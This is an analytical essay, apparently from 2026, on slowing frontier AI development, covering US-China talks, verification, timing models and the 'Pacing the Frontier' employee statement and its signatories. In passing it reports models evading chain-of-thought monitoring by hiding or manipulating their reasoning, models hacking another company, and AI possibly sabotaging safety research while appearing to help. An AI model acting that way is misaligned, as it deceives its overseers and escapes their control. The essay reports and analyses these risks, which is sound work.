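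The incident channel could be useful after something like the Hugging Face breach, when a government might otherwise mistake a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would not help either country count chips or inspect a data centre.

Xi has sounded more cautious about AI than Trump. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. China also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). None of this commits China to a limit, and a country that is behind can praise caution without giving up much.

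Around the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By early October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more positive in November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That resembles the second step of Amodei's ladder, but exchanging advice on tests does not oblige anyone to run them. The dialogue also came without a commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

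On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a ban on AI-designed weapons to another round of talks, so the agreement is weak evidence that either government would accept inspections.

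### Would China refuse to pause?

In September, Bessent gave the most common American objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (both remarks reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

He is largely right about a long pause by the US alone. Even MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into such a pause.

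Bessent's argument applies much less to a pause by both countries, because China could keep going if the US stopped alone and still agree to stop if the US verifiably did the same. Nobody knows whether it would agree, because the US has not made the offer. A Chinese official could make Bessent's argument about the US, and each country would then be racing because it expected the other to. Critics of Plan A objected that China might refuse a deal that kept it in second place, but China would also benefit from stopping the US from getting further ahead.

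The claim that nothing else would matter is also open to doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not automatically give a country better factories, more energy or stronger alliances. Bauschard also questions whether the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but that doubt makes it harder to treat losing control of AI as the smaller risk.

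Supporters of arms control reply that verification is meant for countries that distrust each other. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using decades of experience with verification to design checks that work during periods of rivalry. Under a 1987 treaty, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each country monitored the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. So Bessent has good reason not to rely on a promise, but his argument is weaker if the US could check it.

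Checks can be imperfect as long as they expose cheating early enough for the other country to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs a year to gain a decisive lead, they have a 93% chance of finding it in time. If automated research cuts the year to three months, the chance falls to 49%. Missiles took years to design and build, so Cold War inspectors had time that AI inspectors may not have.

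Negotiations could also take too long. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1991 START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years. An AI agreement might go faster if governments were frightened enough, but they would still have to finish the sensors and train the inspectors. To be able to check a slowdown in a few years, they would have to start that work before they know whether they will ever agree to one.

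## Would slowing down make AI safer?

Training inspectors and building sensors is worthwhile only if slower development would make AI safer. The main argument that it would is that safety work takes calendar time and AI's capabilities are advancing faster than that work, so safety could catch up if companies advanced capabilities more slowly.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might need more time to survive, yet opposes slowing down, is in effect planning for everyone to die in the cases where it does. He complains that people often avoid this reasoning. His challenge is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely those cases are or whether a slowdown would help in practice.

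### What each step assumes

The first step assumes that companies can't buy faster safety work, which is partly true. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would use extra time to study how models work internally, investigate incidents of misbehaviour and give outside auditors practice at overseeing companies. Auditors can't get years of practice in a month, however much money they have. But companies could speed up some of the research by giving it more people and computing power, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks they all invest far too little in it.

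The second step is hard to test because there is no common scale for capability and safety. Some of the best evidence comes from *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a 6 September essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. It explains that OpenAI checks whether alignment training has worked mainly by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI's evaluations show that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

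The last two problems come directly from models becoming more capable, which supports the second step. But Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment may be improving even as it becomes harder to check.

The third step assumes that a slowdown would delay capabilities more than safety research. Suppose each generation of models needs 12 months of safety work, but a new one arrives every six months. Researchers finish half the work before they have to start again. If a slowdown stretches the gap to 12 months, they can finish it all. But if the slowdown also halves the speed of safety research, they still finish only half.

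The value of more time also depends on how fast safety research is progressing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. He found that the longest worthwhile delays occur when safety progress is neither fast nor very slow, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and waiting achieves little if progress is very slow.

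### Does safety research need more capable AI?

Slowing capabilities could also slow safety research if that research needs the newest models. Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that came out of capability research: training models on people's ratings of their answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only when models learned to reason in words. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system with human-level general ability exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his model, he assumes that very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months, fast progress lasts for about another year, and then the easy discoveries run out.

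The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving sees less value in experiments on the newest models. He argued in an interview written up by Tom Reed that they can only approximate superintelligence from below, and that alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing returns. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to rely more on theory. During a slowdown, researchers could also still study the models companies have already trained, which nobody fully understands. So this objection is strong against freezing development for decades, but much weaker against spending an extra six months on a new model before training the next.

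In his essay, Pachocki says he wants capable AI to help solve alignment, and that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. But he also believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The two claims are consistent, because one is about what kind of AI people will need and the other is about how fast to build it. OpenAI could train a more capable model, spend months using it for alignment research, and only then train its successor. Pachocki favours this kind of combination, in which companies steer automated research towards safety and slow down together when they need to.

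His plan would fail if an AI capable enough to solve alignment were already too dangerous to build without the solution. It also has no clear stopping point, because attackers will keep getting better AI and the need for defence could justify each new model. Pachocki warns against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness", but he doesn't specify in the essay what level of capability would be enough. His November proposal to cap capability until monitoring reaches agreed milestones partly addresses this.

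Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole, but OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. This is consistent with a company preferring to slow down only if others do.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

During a pause, companies could keep buying chips and finding better algorithms, then use them all at once when the pause ended. This potential is called an overhang. If effective compute normally grew twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, the first training run after a one-year pause could use 12 times as much as the last one before it. Companies would end up roughly where they would have been without the pause, but they would have skipped the models in between, which might have revealed problems while those problems were still small.

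The size of the overhang is uncertain, partly because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. Governments could also control how quickly training resumes. If each new training run could use at most twice the effective compute of the last and had to be followed by three months of testing, companies would need four runs, or about a year, to use up a twelvefold overhang. Carlsmith prefers rules like this, which apply at each new level of capability, to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race.

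That answer works only while the rules last. If they collapsed, companies would use the whole overhang of chips and ideas at once, which is why Forethought objected to data centres growing so much under Plan A. A slowdown creates a smaller overhang than a pause because companies keep using some of the new chips and ideas.

### Would less careful developers take the lead?

Besides the worry that China would not pause, there is a similar domestic worry that if only the companies most concerned about safety slow down, the others will move ahead. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, supports a worldwide pause but describes a partial one as much harder to judge.

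Carlsmith calculates how quickly a small project could catch up with a frontier that had stopped advancing. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, unless automated research sped it up. He concludes that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

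The strength of this objection also depends on how much safer the careful developer is. In one of Carlsmith's invented examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Letting a rival that will race regardless win therefore adds 10 percentage points of risk, while slowing down together removes 40. So the objection holds against slowing down alone for longer than your lead, but the example also shows how valuable an agreement could be.

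Irving thinks companies should stop even without an agreement. In his view, it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab after the summer's incidents, and one lab stopping would make it easier for the next to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

Slowing down could also affect risks other than extinction. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that it could help an authoritarian government gain permanent power.

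### The people who can't wait

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On those figures, if superintelligence had to be launched now or never, launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

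His conclusions are less extreme when people can also wait for advanced AI to become safer. In many of the cases he considers, the best policy is to develop it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

Carlsmith starts from the share of people who die each year, about 0.75%. Even if safe superintelligence would end all those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.4% of people now alive. By that measure, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years implies a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would raise the threshold to about 1.25 points. Either reduction looks easy to achieve if the risk starts at 40%, but not if it starts at 1%. Carlsmith criticises some supporters of pausing for ignoring this.

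Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Including them makes longer delays easier to justify, because extinction would also prevent every later life. His analysis implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, but not all of them do. Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead* and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

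A slowdown would not have to delay every benefit of AI, since people could spend years learning to use existing models better. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that when automated research crosses a danger threshold, companies should move people and compute to new applications or safety work. Patients, for example, would get more from today's AI, though they would wait longer for any cure that needed a more capable model.

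### The case against the employees' statement

Critics attacked *Pacing the Frontier* as soon as it came out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

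Sinofsky's point is fair to the chief executives, who can pause training at their own companies and sometimes have, but less fair to an engineer who wants every company to slow down. The suspicion about competition is hard to judge because the statement proposes no particular rule. A licence that only a large company could afford would help the incumbents, while a limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrain them.

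Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too weak. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better, but thought that far fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

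On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued instead that the most important question about superintelligence is who will have access to it, in a Wall Street Journal article titled *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which could let one person win in court even when in the wrong if no one else had one, but would make justice fairer than it is today if everyone did. He wants powerful AI spread widely so that people and institutions can keep each other in check, and regards extreme concentration of power in the name of safety as dangerous in itself. He accepts that biological risks need more coordination between governments.

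Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* presented this article as disagreement with the petition, but the article never mentions the petition or pacing. Someone could want everyone to have access to AI and also want frontier AI to advance more slowly.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August, Zuckerberg warns that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead. He also rejects the idea that enough time would let companies perfect alignment, because people's values conflict and no single AI could serve them all. He expects alignment to improve as billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents.

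His point about values is right, but many supporters of pacing have a more basic worry, that developers can't reliably make a model follow anyone's values. Public scrutiny would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute pointed out to Fortune (2026) that Meta's own models had hacked another company, and asked why Meta thought it could control something far smarter.

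### Who would control the pace?

Zuckerberg's concern about power is a serious objection to any body strong enough to slow AI everywhere. It is also one of Carlsmith's main worries, though he thinks the danger is manageable within one country. A regulator there can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the US aviation regulator approves planes without building them.

This separation is harder between countries. A company that wanted permission to train its next model might have to show international inspectors its most valuable secrets, and rivals would assume some of the inspectors were spies. Governments might then merge their projects, or one country might enforce the rules through military dominance. Policing research into algorithms would also require a level of surveillance that Carlsmith considers frightening.

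Governments could reduce the danger by splitting authority between several bodies, publishing decisions and setting dates on which powers expire. But an unrestricted race could also concentrate power, as Zuckerberg's August essay acknowledges. Meta describes a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Zuckerberg proposes that companies devote most of their compute to people's own goals. Suppose they reserve 95% for this and a self-improving system gets the other 5%. If the system became 100 times as efficient before anyone could copy its methods, it would have about five times as much effective compute as everyone else combined. A speed limit could help preserve the balance he wants by giving others time to catch up.

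The objection therefore weighs heavily against a decades-long worldwide ban that polices research, but much less against a domestic rule that makes companies wait 60 days.

### Would an early pause waste political support?

If governments paused AI development now and nothing bad happened, many people would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. A second pause would then be harder to achieve, even if it mattered more. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation among the ways a badly timed effort could do harm.

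The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that support for an international deal could also grow, because gradual progress would make AI's dangers visible. He said sceptics of a deal assume those dangers will stay abstract. He would prefer a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to end it, to a pause, which implies that development restarts automatically. Under a moratorium, supporters would not have to win the same argument again every six months.

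If progress is sudden, though, waiting for more support could mean waiting too long. Mowshowitz adds that AI company employees will probably lose their leverage over time, presumably as AI takes over more of their work. Employees can limit the political damage by asking now for the means to slow down and leaving the decision to use them until later, as they did in their statement.

### Six months now or six months later

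One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless and that a year's pause at GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thinks an extra six months could be decisive. AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in AI development, when AI systems can do more of the safety research and going too fast is more dangerous.

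A six-month delay today would give safety researchers six months of work at today's speed. If AI later makes safety research about 3.3 times faster overall, as in the earlier example of Amdahl's law, a six-month delay at that point would give them the equivalent of roughly 20 months of work at today's speed.

The later delay is better only if companies can still arrange it and can trust what the AI produces. If the delay now is certain, and the later one is worth nothing unless both conditions hold, the chance that both hold must be above 30% (6/20) for waiting to be better. The later delay could be worse than useless if the AI sabotaged the research while appearing to help.

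Companies might also have little time to arrange a pause. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that full automation of AI research will bring an improvement as large as that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. If he is right, a company that took a month to organise a pause would see about 30 such improvements before it began. His forecast is extreme, but even a much slower acceleration would leave no time to begin negotiating.

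Ideally the US would slow down both now and later. But if AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up with American companies that stopped, a six-month pause by the US alone would use up roughly half of that margin. These observations would help in choosing when to spend it:

| What to watch | Favours a delay now | Favours a delay later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to safety research | Small, or its results often fail when people check them | Several times faster research, with results that hold up |
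| Monitoring of models | Getting worse, with no replacement | Reliably catches bad behaviour that testers have planted |
| Speed of progress | A new generation could arrive before anyone can react | Warning signs appear months in advance |
| Security | Rivals could easily steal more capable models | Companies can protect them |
| Means of stopping later | No agreement or inspectors in sight | Tested and ready to use |

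In the autumn of 2026 these signs were mixed. Some favoured acting soon, because chain-of-thought monitoring was getting worse, the July breach had shown serious weaknesses in security, and nobody had a tested way to coordinate a stop. OpenAI's agents were already doing more work than its human researchers, which favoured saving some of the delay for later. But the agents still often needed help, and the company had measured research in general, not safety work specifically.

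Governments could base the timing on test results instead of fixing a date. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test a system each time safety work has cut its risk by another 20%, and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than a delay chosen in advance. Although the tests in the model can identify a terrible system, they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one, because systems with those risks pass each test 90% and 80% of the time.

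## What did the July 2026 employee statement ask for, and who signed it?

*Pacing the Frontier* was published by employees on 28 July 2026. Most of its roughly 160 words explain why the world might one day need a way to slow AI development. It takes no position on when development should slow down.

### The statement, clause by clause

The signatories say that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" but that nothing guarantees it. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. This is the boldest claim in the text, but the signatories don't give a probability or a date.

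The signatories then write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. This is easier to agree with than the previous sentence because it doesn't call for a slowdown. With the words "may" and "option", a signatory only has to think it possible that the world will want to slow down at some point. The signatories add that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

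Finally, they ask the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The effort would build on existing work to monitor frontier model releases, presumably including the Trump administration's recent interventions. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

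The request has no deadline or trigger, and the signatories do not name a single tool. The government could satisfy the request by funding research on chip monitoring and opening talks with other countries, without changing any company's training plans. The signatories want to be able to pace automated AI development, which is also the activity inspectors would find hardest to detect.

### What the headlines said

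Many people who saw only the headlines would have misunderstood the request. CNN's story, which ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI so that safety measures could catch up. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* had a similar headline, but its first paragraph correctly described the request as one for tools to slow AI if necessary. OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026) also had an accurate description beneath its headline, in an AI-generated summary.

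These headlines were roughly right about the direction, since speeding AI up wouldn't require an international effort. They were wrong about the timing, unlike The Decoder's headline, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The word "pace" made the mistake easier to make. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it the "more anodyne term" that the frontier companies had settled on. Even some signatories found it vague. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, supported international cooperation but wrote that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing meant.

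### Who ran it, and which companies backed it

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Encode campaigns for AI regulation. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, Axios reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement when it came out. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says that AI may at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, and that the company hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic wrote that its own research on self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond. The signers were individual employees, so Axios overstated the companies' role when it wrote in August that all the frontier companies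 had joined forces to sign the letter.

Signing the statement therefore carried less risk than signing a typical staff petition against management. OpenAI later added its name to a very different letter, a defence of models with downloadable weights that 235 companies had published a few days before the statement, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. A company can consistently support both if it wants open models in general and a way to slow the most advanced ones.

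Signatories could hide their names, and on the first day 267 of the 1,134 (about 24%) did so. Many of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed under his own name, so fear of their employer was probably not their only reason. Some may just have wanted to avoid publicity. Not every named entry gives a full name. The OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as Roon.

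Anyone can check a named signatory's job against a public profile. An anonymous entry shows only an employer, so outsiders have to trust that the organisers confirmed it. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause briefly carried a false signature in Xi Jinping's name. For another statement that year, the Center for AI Safety had people confirm their signatures through their work email addresses. With a check like that, an anonymous signature is about as good as a named one for counting supporters, but it does less to create common knowledge because colleagues and rivals can't tell who signed.

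The category "employees of frontier AI companies" was also slightly loose. The *Pacing the Frontier* list included a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, but such cases are too few to affect the total much.

### How many signed, and from where

The statement had 1,134 signatures by the evening of 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It had 1,171 by the next morning, according to Aletihad's *Over 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026), and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 later that day. Willison gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August. In September, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300".

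These figures differ because people could keep signing after publication. Most had signed by the end of the first day, and the total grew by only 17% over the next five days, despite heavy news coverage and the support of two large employers. The organisers must have done most of their recruiting in private beforehand, so the list depends a good deal on whom they reached.

The table shows where the first 1,134 signatories worked and some of the most senior among them.

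| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
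| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk |
| Others | 18 | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Tantum Collins, chief executive of Inherent |

Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, which is much smaller than Google or Meta. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed within a few days.

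The signatories include people whose own work a slowdown would restrict. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that the company's models were doing more of the work every month and that this had significantly sped up its progress. He did not know where the trend would end and thought it prudent to be able to slow down deliberately.

Some of the signatories don't build AI models. They include recruiters, account executives, a content producer at Meta and an engineer in Meta's virtual-reality division, although SiliconANGLE's headline called the signatories "AI researchers". Their views matter as employees' views, but they don't necessarily know more than an informed outsider about how close automated research is.

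Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg were not on the first day's list, and Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was the one large American developer "conspicuously missing". Chinese developers were also almost entirely absent, although an international effort to pace AI would need them.

Not signing the statement doesn't always mean disagreeing with it. Altman's company had endorsed the statement and helped write it. Earlier in July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test new models before release, and Altman and Musk had backed the idea, according to ABC7. Zuckerberg most clearly held a different view. On the day his own chief scientist's signature appeared, he complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web). It is less clear why no SpaceXAI employees signed. They may have disagreed, worried about how Musk would react, or never been invited.

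### One text, many opinions

On the first day, 70 signatories, about 6% of the total, added a public comment. The *Pacing the Frontier* comments show that some of these signatories have little in common.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to pace. He hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather people planned it than improvised during a crisis. Dawn Song called pacing "heavy-handed" and potentially extreme, and said the world might never need it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

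Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took a similar position in a separate post that Mowshowitz quotes. He did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for one. He also thought an agreement could begin with only the US and China.

David Clyde, a signatory who works on pre-training at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Another signatory, Leo Gao, who wants companies to coordinate to slow the race, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Micah Carroll, who also signed and works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that people may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". He did not ask for either immediately. He wanted governments to build the trust and infrastructure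 first, because they could not do it at short notice.

A few had other priorities. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to put more of its abilities into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would leave control of AI in a few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad.

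Only a handful of the 70 commenters plainly call for slower development soon. Many more want the option to slow down, or express a general fear that society can't keep up. Only one mentions the Hugging Face breach, which fits Krueger's guess that the unease had several causes. People who write a comment probably feel more strongly than those who just sign, so the comments are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is.

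People who disagree this much can still agree to prepare for a slowdown because preparing involves a much smaller loss than slowing down. Suppose building the tools means a loss of 1 unit, a slowdown means a loss of 20, and failing to slow down when it is necessary means a loss of 100. Let *p* be the chance that a slowdown will prove necessary.

- Doing nothing costs 100*p* on average.
- Building the tools and slowing down at once costs 21.
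- Building the tools and waiting costs 1 + 20*p*, if the danger is sure to give enough warning.

On these numbers, the tools are worth building if *p* is above 1.25%, and waiting is better than slowing down at once unless the danger is certain. But if the warning would come too late half the time, the expected loss from waiting is 1 + 60*p*, and slowing down immediately is better if *p* is above one-third. So two signatories could agree about the size of the danger but disagree about slowing down today because only one of them expects a warning in time.

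### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares criticised nearly every clause of the statement. He thought its opening hid how alarmed experts are. In his view, they disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately, and they would look bad if their joint statement began with how much the bridge could improve commutes.

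He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because a reader might think of today's models breaking out of test environments, while a signatory might mean that future machines could replace humanity. He saw the reference to existing monitoring work as a pretence that someone had the problem under control. He was still glad that the statement existed and called it decent by the standards of 2024.

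Mowshowitz agreed that the text was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended the choice. He argued that what a letter includes affects who will sign it, and that adding more to this one would have lost important supporters. The statement separated preparing from acting, used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not explicitly describe the threat to humanity's survival. He read the line about existing monitoring as an appeal to the White House, which would find it easier to extend its own policy than to adopt someone else's.

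The comments partly support him. Achiam and Sawyer had enough reservations about this text that they probably wouldn't have signed a much stronger one. But Soares's version also included the words "may need the option", and some cautious signatories might have accepted it. Since nobody circulated the two versions side by side, we can only guess how many signatures the softer wording gained.

The ambiguity also makes the statement harder to act on. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that it did not specify what form an intervention should take, or give evidence of the danger that would persuade lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought it would have been a serious mistake to try, and he is probably right if the aim was to gather signatures. But a government cannot tell from the statement which interventions AI company employees would support.

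### Stronger requests, fewer insiders

Earlier open letters offer some evidence of how a stronger request affects who signs. Two date from 2023, when companies were a long way from automating their research. In March of that year, four months after ChatGPT launched, researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause, according to a later Axios newsletter. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute organised both the pause letter and the October 2025 letter on superintelligence.

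| Text | What it asked for | When | Frontier company leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately | None from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk | No specific action | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| Superintelligence letter, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Immediately | None |
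| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government support for building tools | Tools now, slowdown only if needed | Amodei |

The leaders of the three companies all signed the text that required nothing of them, but none signed either text that would have stopped their work. Musk signed the pause letter, but he did not announce his own AI company until that July. Some employees went further than their leaders, including Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who signed both the pause letter and the 2026 statement.

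These texts differ in more than the strength of their requests. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group that many people in the industry distrusted, and by 2026 AI was much more capable and the companies' own warnings were more urgent. Some people who refused to sign in 2023 might accept a pause today. The signature totals are also not comparable, because anyone could sign the 2025 letter but only employees could sign the 2026 statement.

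The target of a request also matters. The 2026 signatories directed theirs at the US government. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published by current and former OpenAI employees in June 2024, asked AI companies to protect whistleblowers. This modest request would not have slowed any research, but it was directed at the companies themselves and had only 13 signatures, several of them anonymous.

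## How much staff support does the signature count show?

Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of 28 July 2026, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They are a small part of these companies' combined staff, which numbers in the tens of thousands, or hundreds of thousands if all of Google counts. The signature share adjusts for company size by dividing the number of a company's employees who signed by its headcount.

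Later that day, the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated what share of staff had signed at three companies, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. At Anthropic 546 of 5,567 people had signed (9.8%), at OpenAI 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) and at Google 199 of 10,219 (1.9%). The combined total was 1,095 of 26,259 (4.2%). On these figures, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's.

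The signature counts are fairly reliable, but the headcounts are much less certain. Trask counted signatures by searching the statement's web page for each company's name, which overcounts slightly because a few entries contain the name twice (one signatory works at "Google DeepMind, Google"). The total number of signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,324 by 2 August. If the new total was spread across the companies in the same proportions as before, the share of staff who had signed rose to about 11.2% at Anthropic, 3.7% at OpenAI and 2.2% at Google.

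### Who counts as an employee?

Trask took his headcounts from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs. A count of profiles can include contractors, interns and people who left months ago, and it leaves out anyone without a profile.

For OpenAI the difference could be very large. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, last updated on 16 July, gives the company roughly 4,500 employees, less than half the LinkedIn figure. That number may have been out of date. Fortune (2026) had reported the same 4,500 in March, citing the Financial Times, along with a plan to reach about 8,000 during the year, and a company hiring that fast would have grown by July. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*, a page from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, gives 10,021 for the second quarter of 2026. This is close to LinkedIn's figure, but it is weak confirmation if Revelio also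 relies on online profiles.

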